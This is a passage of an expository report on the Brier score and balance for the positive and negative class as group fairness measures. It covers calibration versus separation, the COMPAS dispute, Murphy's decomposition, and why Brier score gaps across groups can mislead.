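# The Brier score and balance for the positive and negative class as measures of group fairness

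## Risk scores, groups and two kinds of fairness test

The Brier score, balance for the positive class and balance for the negative class are statistics for comparing how well a risk score serves different groups of people. A risk score is an estimate of how likely a person is to have some outcome, such as a new arrest within two years or death within 28 days of entering hospital. Judges, doctors and lenders use such scores for people who differ by race, sex, age and other characteristics. Most proposals for checking whether a score is fair to those groups involve computing some quantity separately for each group and seeing whether the results match.

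The hard part is choosing which quantity to compare between groups. Some tests compare the later outcomes of people who had the same score, while others compare the earlier scores of people who had the same outcome. A score can pass a test of one kind and fail a test of the other, as a small example with made-up numbers can show.

### Scores, outcomes and errors

S is the score, a probability between 0 and 1, and Y is the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. People with Y = 1 are positives and people with Y = 0 are negatives. A positive outcome can be desirable, as when a student passes a test, or undesirable, as when a parolee commits a new crime (Garg, Villasenor and Foggo, 2020, *Fairness Metrics*). The base rate of a group is the share of its members who are positives.

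A score alone settles nothing. A judge who must release or detain someone needs a cut-off, and the usual device is a threshold t, which flags everyone whose score is above it as a predicted positive. Where to put t depends on what each kind of mistake costs. A court that regards needless detention as much worse than a missed reoffender would set it high. Once the threshold is in place, three rates describe how the flags compare with the outcomes:

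- The false positive rate is the share of actual negatives whom the threshold flags, P(S > t | Y = 0).
- The false negative rate is the share of actual positives whom the threshold misses, P(S ≤ t | Y = 1).
- The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who turn out positive, P(Y = 1 | S > t).

The vertical bar means "among people with", and the condition to its right determines the denominator. A person in the negative class who scores above the threshold lowers the positive predictive value, whose denominator is everyone above the threshold, and raises the false positive rate, whose denominator is everyone in the negative class.

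Suppose there are two groups of 100 people each. Everyone has a score of either 0.2 or 0.8, and the threshold is 0.5.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with score 0.2 | 50 | 80 |
| Positives among them | 10 | 16 |
| People with score 0.8 | 50 | 20 |
| Positives among them | 40 | 16 |
| Base rate | 50/100 = 0.50 | 32/100 = 0.32 |
| Positive predictive value | 40/50 = 0.80 | 16/20 = 0.80 |
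| False positive rate | 10/50 = 0.20 | 4/68 = 0.06 |
| False negative rate | 10/50 = 0.20 | 16/32 = 0.50 |

In both groups, four in five flagged people turn out positive, but the error rates differ. A negative person in group A is more than three times as likely to score above the threshold as a negative person in group B. The threshold also misses half of group B's positives and only a fifth of group A's. Moving the threshold within the gap between 0.2 and 0.8 does not change these figures, because nobody has a score in that gap.

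In the example, a score of 0.2 means a 20% chance of the outcome in both groups, and a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance. The groups differ only in how many people have each score, and nothing in the example treats them differently on purpose.

### Calibration, sufficiency and separation

The property that holds in the example is calibration within groups: in each group, among people with score s, a share s turn out positive. With G for group, the condition is

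P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = s, for every score s and every group g.

In group A, 10/50 = 0.2 and 40/50 = 0.8. In group B, 16/80 = 0.2 and 16/20 = 0.8. All four fractions equal the corresponding scores, so calibration within groups holds exactly.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, explain why calibration is desirable. Suppose a score is not calibrated, and people with a score of 0.8 reoffend 90% of the time in one group and 60% of the time in another. A judge who knows this has an incentive to interpret the same score differently depending on the defendant's group. Calibration removes that incentive. Even a calibrated score, however, describes the whole set of people who share it rather than each individual, and some subset of them may reoffend at a much higher or lower rate.

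A slightly weaker condition drops the demand that the observed share equal the score and keeps only the demand that it be the same in every group. In *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan use the name sufficiency for it. In words, the outcome is independent of group given the score. In symbols,

Y ⊥ G | S,

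where ⊥ stands for "is independent of". Once you know the score, learning the person's group tells you nothing more about the outcome. If the scores in the example were 3 and 9 on a ten-point scale instead of 0.2 and 0.8, sufficiency would still hold, but calibration could not, because a 3 is not a probability. The difference is one of labelling. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan prove that any score with sufficiency becomes calibrated within groups if you replace each score value by the share of positives among the people who have it.

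Researchers use the word "calibration" loosely. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, uses it for what this report calls sufficiency. Garg and colleagues do the same, and reserve "calibration within groups" for the stricter condition. A claim that a tool "is calibrated across groups" may therefore refer to either condition.

Separation reverses the roles of score and outcome. It is the condition that the score is independent of group given the outcome:

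S ⊥ G | Y.

Separation means that scores have the same distribution in every group among positives, and also among negatives. If it holds, any threshold that applies to everyone produces equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates across groups, because these rates are the shares of negatives and positives that fall on the wrong side of the threshold. Separation fails in the example. The low score goes to 40 of group A's 50 negatives (80%) and 64 of group B's 68 (94%). The high score goes to 80% of positives in group A and 50% in group B.

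Sufficiency compares outcomes across groups among people with the same score. This comparison is relevant to a judge who knows a defendant's score but does not yet know the outcome, and wants to know what the score means for this defendant. Separation compares scores across groups among people with the same outcome. Someone who was detained but would never have reoffended belongs to the negative class, and has reason to ask how often people in that class get a high score in each group.

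### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial tool that scores defendants in the United States on their risk of reoffending. The private company Northpointe, now called Equivant, developed it. On 23 May 2016, the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation that called the software biased against Black people. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) describes the investigation as a notable event that helped propel research on algorithmic fairness.

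ProPublica's companion piece, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, describes the method. The reporters obtained two years of scores from the sheriff's office of Broward County, Florida, which used COMPAS mainly for decisions about release before trial, and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. The scores run from 1 to 10. Northpointe labels 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high, and ProPublica counted medium and high together as "higher risk". It defined a reoffender as someone with a new arrest within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and some other minor matters. All the figures below are therefore based on arrests, which are not the same as crimes.

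| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| Share with a medium or high score | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 805/1,795 = 45% | 349/1,488 = 23% |
| False negative rate | 532/1,901 = 28% | 461/966 = 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 1,369/2,174 = 63% | 505/854 = 59% |

As with groups A and B, the group with the higher base rate has the higher false positive rate and the lower false negative rate, while the positive predictive values are close. ProPublica based its case on the error rates. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk score.

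Northpointe argued that a higher-risk label was about equally accurate for both races, as measured by positive predictive value, and that the unequal error rates were "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" on groups whose scores have different distributions. In September 2016, three criminologists who did not represent the company, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, published a more careful defence, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They used ProPublica's data on 5,278 Black and white defendants to compare rearrest rates at the same level of risk. In the low category, 29% of white and 35% of Black defendants had a new arrest, compared with 53% and 56% in the medium category and 73% and 75% in the high category. They also fitted a regression that predicted rearrest from the ten-point score, age, sex and race. Race was not statistically significant once the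 score was in the model. They concluded that a given score corresponds to roughly the same likelihood of reoffending for either race.

That is a test of sufficiency, since a COMPAS score of 7 does not come with a stated probability. Sufficiency seems to hold well for general reoffending, despite a six-point gap in the low category. It holds less closely for COMPAS's separate score for violent reoffending, where the rearrest rates for white and Black defendants were 9% and 13% in the low category, 22% and 27% in the medium, and 38% and 47% in the high. Flores and colleagues found no significant effect of race there either, but they had a smaller sample and far fewer rearrests. Black defendants had the higher rearrest rate in every category of both scores, so any failure of sufficiency is in the opposite direction from the one ProPublica's headline might lead a reader to expect.

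Some of the criticism of ProPublica was about details. Flores and colleagues objected to grouping medium scores with high ones. When they counted only high scores as a flag, the false positive rates fell to 14% for Black and 5% for white defendants, and the false negative rates rose to 62% and 80%. The rates changed a lot, but the disparity remained. Chouldechova found unequal error rates across the whole range of cut-offs. Flores and colleagues also complained that Northpointe had designed its recidivism scales for people on probation or parole, not for defendants awaiting trial. That's a fair point, but Broward County was using the scales on defendants awaiting trial, so the criticism applies at least as much to the county as to the reporters.

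Flores and colleagues also objected to a regression in which ProPublica predicted the score from race, later reoffending, criminal history, age and sex, and found Black defendants 45% more likely to get a higher score. They thought this had the variables backwards, since the score comes before the reoffending. As a forecast, it is backwards. But separation is a claim about scores among people with the same outcome, and a regression that uses the outcome as a predictor of the score is a natural way to examine it. Their objection therefore amounts to a rejection of conditioning on the outcome at all.

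ProPublica confused the two directions in its reply to Northpointe, writing that 45% of Black defendants with higher-risk scores were misclassified, against 23% of white ones. Those are the false positive rates, and their denominators are the people with no new arrest. Of the 2,174 Black defendants with higher-risk scores, 805 (37%) had no new arrest, compared with 349 of 854 white defendants (41%). Dividing the same 805 and 349 people by the number with no new arrest makes the tool look harsher on Black defendants, while dividing by the number with higher-risk scores makes it look slightly harsher on white defendants. The statistician Andrew Gelman, whom ProPublica quoted in the same reply, described the situation more accurately when he said the system might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and biased from the defendant's.

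By the end of 2016, few people disputed the arithmetic. Kleinberg and colleagues thought the critics had correctly shown that the scores lacked balance and the defenders had correctly shown that they were calibrated. ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* reported that four groups of scholars, working separately, had found that no score can be equally predictive and equally wrong for both races when their base rates differ. Broward County officials said they had not changed how they used the scores.

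Balance for the positive class compares groups' average scores among people who had the outcome, and balance for the negative class does the same among people who did not. Both extend the comparison of error rates to the scores themselves, so they need no threshold. Brier score parity compares the average squared difference between score and outcome over everyone in each group. *What is Fair?* (Gao, Chou and colleagues, 2024) lists it under neither separation nor sufficiency.

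## What the Brier score measures

The squared difference used in Brier score parity comes from weather forecasting. Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, proposed it in 1950 to grade forecasters who gave a percentage chance of rain instead of a yes or no. Medical researchers now use it widely to judge models that predict disease. It measures overall accuracy, which depends only partly on calibration.

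### Brier's proposal

By 1950, meteorologists had argued for more than half a century about how to grade forecasts. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried about forecasters who choose their forecasts to get a good grade, which Brier called "hedging". If the grading formula is arbitrary, working out which forecast will earn a good grade may be easier than working out what the weather will do. Brier wanted a formula that would give forecasters no reason to announce anything except what they believed.

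On each occasion the forecaster gives a probability to every category, such as rain and no rain. Brier's formula takes the difference between each probability and what happened (1 for the category that occurred, 0 for the others), squares the differences, adds them up, and averages the totals over all occasions. The score ranges from 0, for a forecaster who is always certain and right, to 2, for one who is always certain and wrong.

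The version in use today for yes-or-no outcomes looks only at the probability of the positive outcome. For n people with scores Sᵢ and outcomes Yᵢ,

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (Sᵢ − Yᵢ)².

The binary form of the Brier score runs from 0 to 1 and is half of Brier's original score. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain and the day stays dry, the forecast is off by 0.7 for both rain and no rain, so the original formula counts the squared error of 0.49 twice.

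Brier illustrated the score with ten real forecasts, and it rained on three of those occasions. The forecaster scored 0.19, or 0.095 on today's scale. Someone who could not tell the occasions apart and gave a 30% chance of rain every time would have scored 0.42, or 0.21 on today's scale. All later figures use today's scale.

For group A of the two-group example, the calculation is as follows.

| Score | Outcome | People | Squared error per person | Total |
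|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 10 | 0.64 | 6.4 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 40 | 0.04 | 1.6 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 40 | 0.04 | 1.6 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 10 | 0.64 | 6.4 |

The totals add up to 16, and dividing by 100 people gives a Brier score of 0.16. Most of that comes from the 20 people whose outcomes went against their scores. A forecast of 0.5 for everyone always has a Brier score of 0.25, since every error is then 0.5.

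### Why honest probabilities do best

Suppose a person's true risk is q and the forecast is p. With probability q the outcome is 1 and the squared error is (1 − p)². With probability 1 − q the outcome is 0 and the squared error is p². The expected score is therefore

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster cannot change q(1 − q), which depends only on the true risk. The other part, (p − q)², is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so the forecaster gets the best expected score by giving the true probability. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper.

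If the true risk is 0.2, a forecast of 0.2 has an expected score of 0.16. A forecast of 0.3 raises the expected score to 0.17, and a forecast of 0 raises it to 0.20. An error of 0.1 always adds 0.01 to the expected score, whether the forecast is too high or too low and whatever the true risk.

The squaring matters here. A simpler measure would be the absolute error, the plain distance between forecast and outcome, whose expected value is

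q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p = q + p(1 − 2q).

The expected absolute error is a straight line in p, so its lowest point is at one end. The best forecast is 0 whenever the true risk is below one half and 1 whenever it is above. In group A, the honest scores have an average absolute error of 0.32, because 20 people are off by 0.8 and 80 people are off by 0.2. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 reduces the average to 0.20. A developer who wanted the lowest absolute error would therefore have to tell a court that half of group A had no chance of reoffending, when one in five of that half will. The same rounding worsens the Brier score from 0.16 to 0.20. Brier warned forecasters that they could not beat the system by "putting down only zeros and unities" without the skill to justify it.

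Strict properness guarantees that the true probability gets the best score on average, but not that people will agree with how the score ranks two wrong forecasts. Hoessly (2025), in *On Misconceptions About the Brier Score in Binary Prediction Models*, repeats an example from earlier work in which the true risk is 10%. A forecast of 0% has an expected score of 0.1, and a forecast of 25% has an expected score of 0.1125. The 0% forecast scores better because it is 10 percentage points from the truth instead of 15. Many people would still prefer the 25% forecast, because the 0% forecast rules out something that happens one time in ten.

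### Murphy's decomposition

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts, which separate calibration from everything else that affects the score. A shorter derivation than Murphy's starts from the identity above.

Sort people by score. Let rₖ be the share of positives among those with score sₖ, and let wₖ be the fraction of the whole group who have that score. Within each set, the observed share rₖ takes the place of the true risk q, so the average squared error is (sₖ − rₖ)² + rₖ(1 − rₖ). Averaging over all the sets gives

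Brier score = Σ wₖ(sₖ − rₖ)² + Σ wₖrₖ(1 − rₖ).

Now let b be the base rate, which is the weighted average of the rₖ. The mean of a set of squares equals the square of the mean plus the variance, so Σ wₖrₖ² = b² + Σ wₖ(rₖ − b)². Putting this into the sum on the right turns it into b(1 − b) − Σ wₖ(rₖ − b)², and the whole becomes

Brier score = Σ wₖ(sₖ − rₖ)² − Σ wₖ(rₖ − b)² + b(1 − b),

or, in words, miscalibration minus resolution plus uncertainty.

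Miscalibration is the average squared gap between a score and the share of people with that score who turn out positive. It is zero when the scores are calibrated. Meteorologists call it "reliability", which is confusing because a higher value means the scores are less reliable.

Resolution measures how well the scores separate people into sets with different risks. It is zero if the share of positives is the same at every score, and higher resolution improves the Brier score by lowering it. Its formula contains rₖ but not sₖ, so changing the scores' numerical values doesn't affect resolution if the sets stay the same.

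Uncertainty depends only on the base rate, so changing the model cannot alter it. It is the Brier score of a forecaster who predicts the base rate for everyone, and it is largest, at 0.25, when half the group is positive.

Siegert (2017), in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, explains miscalibration and resolution by replacing each score with the observed share of positives among the people who received it. Miscalibration is the amount by which this replacement lowers the Brier score. Resolution is how much lower the Brier score is with these new scores than with a forecast of the base rate for everyone.

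For group A, miscalibration is 0 because the shares, 0.2 and 0.8, equal the scores. Each share is 0.3 away from the base rate of 0.5, so resolution is 0.3² = 0.09. Uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The sum is 0 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.16, as before.

Changing the labels while leaving the people and their outcomes alone shows how the parts behave.

| Scores for the lower-risk and higher-risk halves of group A | Miscalibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
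|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 (labels swapped) | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.52 |

The scores of 0.1 and 0.9 are overconfident. People with a score of 0.1 have the outcome twice as often as predicted. A forecast of 0.5 for everyone is perfectly calibrated, since half of the group is positive. But the overconfident scores have the better Brier score, 0.17 against 0.25, despite their worse calibration, because they separate people at low risk from people at high risk.

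That may well be the right choice, because the overconfident scores contain useful information and anyone who knows about the overconfidence can correct it. But it means the Brier score cannot test calibration. Comparing Brier scores isolates calibration only when the two sets of scores sort people equally well, as the 0.2 and 0.8 labels and the 0.1 and 0.9 labels do.

Real risk scores often have many decimal places, so every person may have a different score. Each set then contains one person, and each observed share is either 0 or 1. As a result, the formula counts the entire Brier score as miscalibration, even for an excellent model. Analysts usually avoid this by grouping scores into bins, but then the parts no longer add up exactly to the Brier score, and their sizes depend on how the scores are binned.

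Siegert illustrates both effects with forecasts of whether each of 27 European summers would be warmer than the one before. The Brier score was 0.139. With five bins, miscalibration was 0.022 and resolution was 0.125. With a smooth logistic curve instead, they were 0.010 and 0.113. The components failed to add up by only a trivial amount (less than 0.0001), but the estimate of miscalibration more than halved. Twenty-seven summers is a very small sample, and the choice of method should matter less with thousands of people. Still, estimating miscalibration always requires a choice of method that computing the Brier score does not.

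*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) shows that every proper score, like the Brier score, splits into parts for reliability, resolution and uncertainty. The Brier score is special in that its parts are simple squared distances.

### Common misreadings

The Brier score depends heavily on the risks in the population, but people often read it as a grade on a fixed scale, with 0 as the top grade. Hoessly lists five misconceptions about the score in clinical research, most of which come from overlooking this dependence.

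If a patient's true risk is 0.1 and the forecast is 0.2, the error adds 0.01 to the expected score. If the true risk rises from 0.1 to 0.2 and the forecast stays equal to it, the expected score rises by 0.07, seven times as much as the error added.

Hoessly also simulated patients, each with a true risk and an outcome drawn at random with that probability. The forecasts either matched the true risks or missed them by a known amount. In one population, the risks were spread evenly between 0 and 1. In two others, they came from models that Hoessly fitted to a US health survey, one for osteoporosis (7% of people) and one for smoking (26%). The results below are for samples of 1,000 patients.

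| Population | Forecasts | Median Brier score | Middle 95% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks uniform from 0 to 1 | Perfect | 0.167 | 0.154 to 0.179 |
| Risks uniform from 0 to 1 | Random errors of up to 0.2 | 0.179 | 0.165 to 0.193 |
| Smoking | Perfect | 0.168 | 0.156 to 0.181 |
| Smoking | 0.1 too high | 0.178 | 0.169 to 0.188 |
| Osteoporosis | Perfect | 0.054 | 0.045 to 0.065 |
| Osteoporosis | 0.1 too high | 0.064 | 0.057 to 0.073 |

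Comparing the Brier scores of two groups with different base rates can be misleading, because one group may be easier to forecast than the other. Perfect forecasts for the uniform population have a median score of 0.167, while osteoporosis forecasts that are too high by 0.1 for every patient have a much lower, and so better, median score of 0.064. The osteoporosis forecasts score better because most people in that population are at low risk, which makes their outcomes easier to predict.

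Matching the base rates doesn't fully solve the problem either. Hoessly included another population with an average risk of 50%, but with more risks near 50% than in the uniform population. Perfect forecasts for this population had a median score of 0.200, worse than the 0.179 for forecasts with random errors in the uniform population. Outcomes are hard to predict for people whose true risk is close to 50%, and two populations with the same base rate can contain very different numbers of such people.

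A model can also be useful even if its score is close to the uncertainty term, b(1 − b). Giving every osteoporosis patient the base rate of 7% would score about 0.065. Perfect forecasts score 0.054, only about 0.011 better, because little more could be known. The forecasts that were 0.1 too high score about the same as the base rate alone. In small samples, chance can hide even a perfect model's advantage. In samples of 300 patients with risks between 0 and 0.2, perfect forecasts did worse than the observed base rate in 6% of runs. Samples of that size are common, as Hoessly cites a review of clinical prediction models in which a quarter of the samples had 353 people or fewer.

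Hoessly's simulations also confirm that a low Brier score is poor evidence of calibration. In the uniform population, one set of forecasts was always 0.1 too high, and another was 0.1 too high or too low with equal probability. Both had a median Brier score of 0.176. On average, however, the first set exceeded the observed rate by 0.095, while the second matched it. A tool that overstates everyone's risk can thus have the same Brier score as one whose errors cancel out, which is a serious limitation for anyone worried that a tool is systematically harsh.

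All of this assumes that each patient has an unobservable true risk between 0 and 1, and the meaning of a "perfect" forecast depends on that assumption. For example, a bone scan might show that some patients with an apparent 7% risk have a risk near 0 and others a risk near 1. Forecasts that used the scan could then score well below 0.054. It seems best to read Hoessly's "perfect" scores as the lowest achievable with a given set of information. Murphy's decomposition doesn't assume a true risk, because it uses only observed shares.

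### Accuracy and the value of decisions

Brier acknowledged in 1950 that the forecasts with the best scores might not be the most useful. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017) made this point in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, criticizing medical researchers who had used the Brier score to recommend models for clinical use.

Their main example is a disease that is fatal if doctors miss it and easy to cure if they catch it, such as an aggressive infection that responds to antibiotics. One patient in five has it. A highly specific test detects 50% of the patients with the disease and clears 95% of those without it. A highly sensitive test detects 95% and clears 50%. Since a missed case is much worse than an unnecessary course of antibiotics, doctors should prefer the sensitive test.

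Assel and colleagues compare the options by net benefit. This is the share of all patients who are true positives, minus the share who are false positives multiplied by t/(1 − t), where the threshold t is the lowest risk at which treatment is worthwhile. If t is 5%, the multiplier is 1/19, which amounts to judging one missed case to be as bad as 19 unnecessary treatments.

| Option | Brier score (lower is better) | Net benefit at a 5% threshold (higher is better) |
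|---|---|---|
| Specific test | 0.140 | 0.098 |
| Sensitive test | 0.410 | 0.169 |
| Treat everyone | 0.800 | 0.158 |
| Treat no one | 0.200 | 0 |
| Model that overestimates risk | 0.171 | 0.158 |
| Model that underestimates risk | 0.154 | 0.148 |

For the Brier scores of the two tests, a positive result counts as a forecast of 1 and a negative result as a forecast of 0, so each score is the share of results that are wrong. Out of 100 patients, the specific test misses 10 cases and raises 4 false alarms, for a total of 14 mistakes. The sensitive test misses 1 case and raises 40 false alarms, for a total of 41. All mistakes count the same, so the specific test scores much better, even though at this threshold it is worse than skipping the test and treating everyone.

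To address the objection that no doctor would take a positive result as certainty, Assel and colleagues recalculate the Brier scores with the actual probability of disease after each result. The scores become 0.117 for the specific test and 0.139 for the sensitive one, so the gap shrinks but the specific test still scores better. The two miscalibrated models show the same pattern. They rank patients equally well, but the one that overestimates risk has the worse Brier score even though it is the safer choice for this disease.

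The example depends on the threshold. At 20% the two tests have equal net benefit, 0.09, and above 20% the specific test is better, so the ranking by Brier score would be correct for a disease with a harsher treatment. Assel and colleagues accept that the Brier score is a reasonable overall measure of the quality of predictions, and they have used it in the early stages of building models. They object to using it to decide whether a test or model should be used in the clinic. Their objection seems right, although net benefit has a drawback too, since somebody has to specify how bad each kind of mistake is.

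The Brier score is exactly twice the average loss from decisions made by applying a threshold to the score, averaged over every threshold from 0 to 1. Suppose a decision-maker flags everyone with a score above t, where a false positive has a loss of t and a false negative has a loss of 1 − t, the losses for which t is the correct threshold. A negative person with score S is a false positive at every threshold below S, so their average loss is the integral of t from 0 to S, which is S²/2, or half their squared error. A positive person with score S is a false negative at every threshold above S, so their average loss is (1 − S)²/2, again half their squared error.

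The Brier score is twice the average loss from decisions based on the predicted probabilities, if the decision-makers' thresholds were spread evenly between 0 and 1. The philosopher Ben Levinstein, building on results by the statistician Mark Schervish, argues that any continuous strictly proper scoring rule is an average of this kind, with some weighting of the possible decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* describes his argument. A doctor with a 5% threshold, or a court with a high one, faces only one of those decisions, so most of the average concerns thresholds that they would never use.

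### Degrees of belief

Philosophers also use the Brier score to measure how accurate a person's beliefs are, apart from any decision. They call a degree of belief between 0 and 1 a "credence". Pettigrew (2018), in *Précis of Accuracy and the Laws of Credence*, takes the ideal credences to be 1 in every truth and 0 in every falsehood, and measures the value of someone's actual credences by their squared distance from that ideal. This measure supports an argument that credences ought to obey the laws of probability. Joyce (1998) developed that argument in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* from a theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti.

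Suppose someone has credence 0.6 that it will rain and 0.2 that it won't. These add up to 0.8 rather than 1, which breaks the laws of probability. If it rains, the squared errors add up to 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.20. If it stays dry, they add up to 0.6² + 0.8² = 1.00. Credences of 0.7 and 0.3 would give 0.18 and 0.98. These are more accurate in both cases, so the person could know that better credences were available without knowing whether it will rain. Credences can be improved on in every case like this exactly when they break the laws of probability.

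Absolute error would not support this argument. Joyce (2009), in *Accuracy and Coherence*, considers the roll of a fair die. Someone with credence 1/6 in each face has an average absolute error of 10/36, whichever face comes up. Someone with credence 0 in each face has an average error of only 6/36, even though these beliefs cannot all be true. Joyce also cites Murphy's decomposition in support of the Brier score, because calibration and the ability to tell truths from falsehoods both seem to matter for accuracy, and the Brier score combines them in a simple way.

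It is less clear whether accuracy requires the Brier score in particular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) gives a version of the theorem that holds for every continuous strictly proper score, so the argument about the laws of probability does not need squared error. Joyce thinks the Brier score is well suited to judging pure accuracy, but allows that other purposes may call for weighting some propositions more than others. He also endorses an argument for squared error from the economist Reinhard Selten. If one of two probabilities is correct and nobody knows which, the penalty for believing the wrong one should be the same either way. The Brier score meets this condition because forecasting p when the true probability is q raises the expected penalty by (p − q)² compared with forecasting q, and swapping p and q leaves that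 amount unchanged.

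## Comparing Brier scores across groups

Brier score parity requires the average squared difference between score and outcome to be the same in every group. With E for the average and G for group, the definition that Gao and colleagues give amounts to

E[(S − Y)² | G = g] = E[(S − Y)² | G = h], for every pair of groups g and h.

One example is a model that enrols high-risk patients in a care-management programme. Parity holds if the model's mean squared error is the same for Black and white patients. The two Brier scores are almost never exactly equal in real data, so analysts report their difference or ratio, often with a confidence interval.

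Two groups can have very different Brier scores even though the model is perfectly calibrated for both, or identical Brier scores even though it badly overstates the risk in one of them. A gap is nevertheless usually misread as a sign that the scores are worse calibrated for one group. For example, the documentation for *eval_bs_parity*, a function that computes the gap in the statistical language R, describes parity as ensuring that predicted probabilities are "equally well calibrated" across groups.

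### Where a gap can come from

Murphy's decomposition applies within each group, so the gap between two groups' Brier scores equals the gap in miscalibration minus the gap in resolution plus the gap in uncertainty. The resolution and uncertainty terms do not measure calibration.

Suppose half of one group and a tenth of another are positive, and a model gives everyone their group's base rate as a score. The scores are calibrated in both groups and equally uninformative, since they don't distinguish between people in the same group. Yet the Brier scores are 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The whole gap of 0.16 is a difference in uncertainty. Hoessly advises comparing Brier scores only within the same population, which is hard to do when checking fairness because that requires comparing populations.

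Hoessly's simulations showed that groups with the same base rate can still differ in how predictable their members are. If half of each group is positive, and the available information separates one group into risks of 0.2 and 0.8 but the other only into risks of 0.4 and 0.6, calibrated scores have a Brier score of 0.16 in the first group and 0.24 in the second. One possible reason for such a difference is poorer records. Gao and colleagues mention family history, an important predictor of cancer that is recorded less reliably for Black participants in self-reported data. Patients in the less predictable group can reasonably complain that their scores are less useful to them and their doctors, even though the scores are calibrated.

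Miscalibration raises the Brier score. For example, rounding group A's scores to 0 and 1 raised it from 0.16 to 0.20. But two groups with base rates of 0.5 and 0.3 also have Brier scores 0.04 apart if each person's score is their group's base rate, even though those scores are calibrated. You therefore can't tell from the size of the gap whether it comes from miscalibration or from different base rates.

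### Three groups with the same Brier score

Groups A and B satisfy Brier score parity exactly, since both have a Brier score of 0.16. This is something of a coincidence, because a calibrated score s has an expected squared error of s(1 − s), which is 0.16 for both 0.2 and 0.8. The number of people with each score therefore doesn't affect the result. In the decomposition, group A has more uncertainty because its base rate is closer to one half, but the scores also separate its members better, and the two differences cancel exactly.

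Another group, C, has 100 people, of whom only 10 are positive. The model scores 8 of the positives and 18 of the 90 negatives at 0.8, and everyone else at 0.2.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Share positive among those scored 0.2 | 20% | 20% | 3% |
| Share positive among those scored 0.8 | 80% | 80% | 31% |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
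| Miscalibration | 0 | 0 | 0.085 |
| Resolution | 0.090 | 0.058 | 0.015 |
| Uncertainty | 0.250 | 0.218 | 0.090 |
| Skill score | 0.36 | 0.26 | −0.78 |
| Mean squared error, positives | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| Mean squared error, negatives | 0.16 | 0.075 | 0.16 |

All three groups have the same Brier score. A judge who read a score of 0.8 as an 80% chance of a positive outcome would be right about groups A and B but badly wrong about group C, where fewer than a third of people with that score turn out positive. Group C's outcomes are so much easier to predict that its low uncertainty offsets the miscalibration in the Brier score.

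### Adjusting for the base rate

A group's skill score is 1 − BS / (b(1 − b)), where BS is the group's Brier score, b is its base rate, and b(1 − b) is the uncertainty term. This equals (resolution − miscalibration) / uncertainty. A skill score of 0 means that the model does no better than predicting the base rate for everyone in the group, and 1 means that it predicts every outcome correctly with certainty.

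The Brier skill score is correctly 0 for both groups in the example with base rates of 0.5 and 0.1. It also shows a difference that parity in Brier scores hides, since the model improves on predicting the base rate by 36% in group A but only 26% in group B. The skill score is negative for group C, because giving everyone a score of 0.1 would do better than using the model.

But the skill score still depends on the base rate. Recalibrating group C by replacing the scores of 0.2 and 0.8 with the observed shares of positives, 0.03 and 0.31, raises its skill score to 0.17, less than half of group A's 0.36. Yet in both groups the higher score goes to 80% of positives and 20% of negatives, so the model separates positives from negatives equally well. The skill score is lower in group C only because positives are rarer there. A low skill score in a group with a low base rate is therefore weak evidence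 that the model works less well for that group. The skill score also becomes unstable when the base rate is very low. At a base rate of 1%, a change of 0.001 in the Brier score changes the skill score by 0.10.

Reporting the whole decomposition for each group seems better than reporting any single adjusted number, because it shows miscalibration separately. However, the decomposition has to be estimated, usually with bins, and in a small group chance alone pushes the observed shares away from the scores, which makes the scores look worse calibrated for that group than they are. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (Prati and Johari, 2026) describes a version without bins, which fits a curve of observed risk against score that never falls. This decomposition is exact, but if the true curve falls somewhere, some of the miscalibration appears as lower resolution instead.

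### Separate scores for positives and negatives

Another repair is to compute the Brier score separately for each outcome. Write α for the average of (1 − S)² among a group's positives and β for the average of S² among its negatives. The overall Brier score is a mixture of the two, weighted by the base rate:

Brier score = bα + (1 − b)β.

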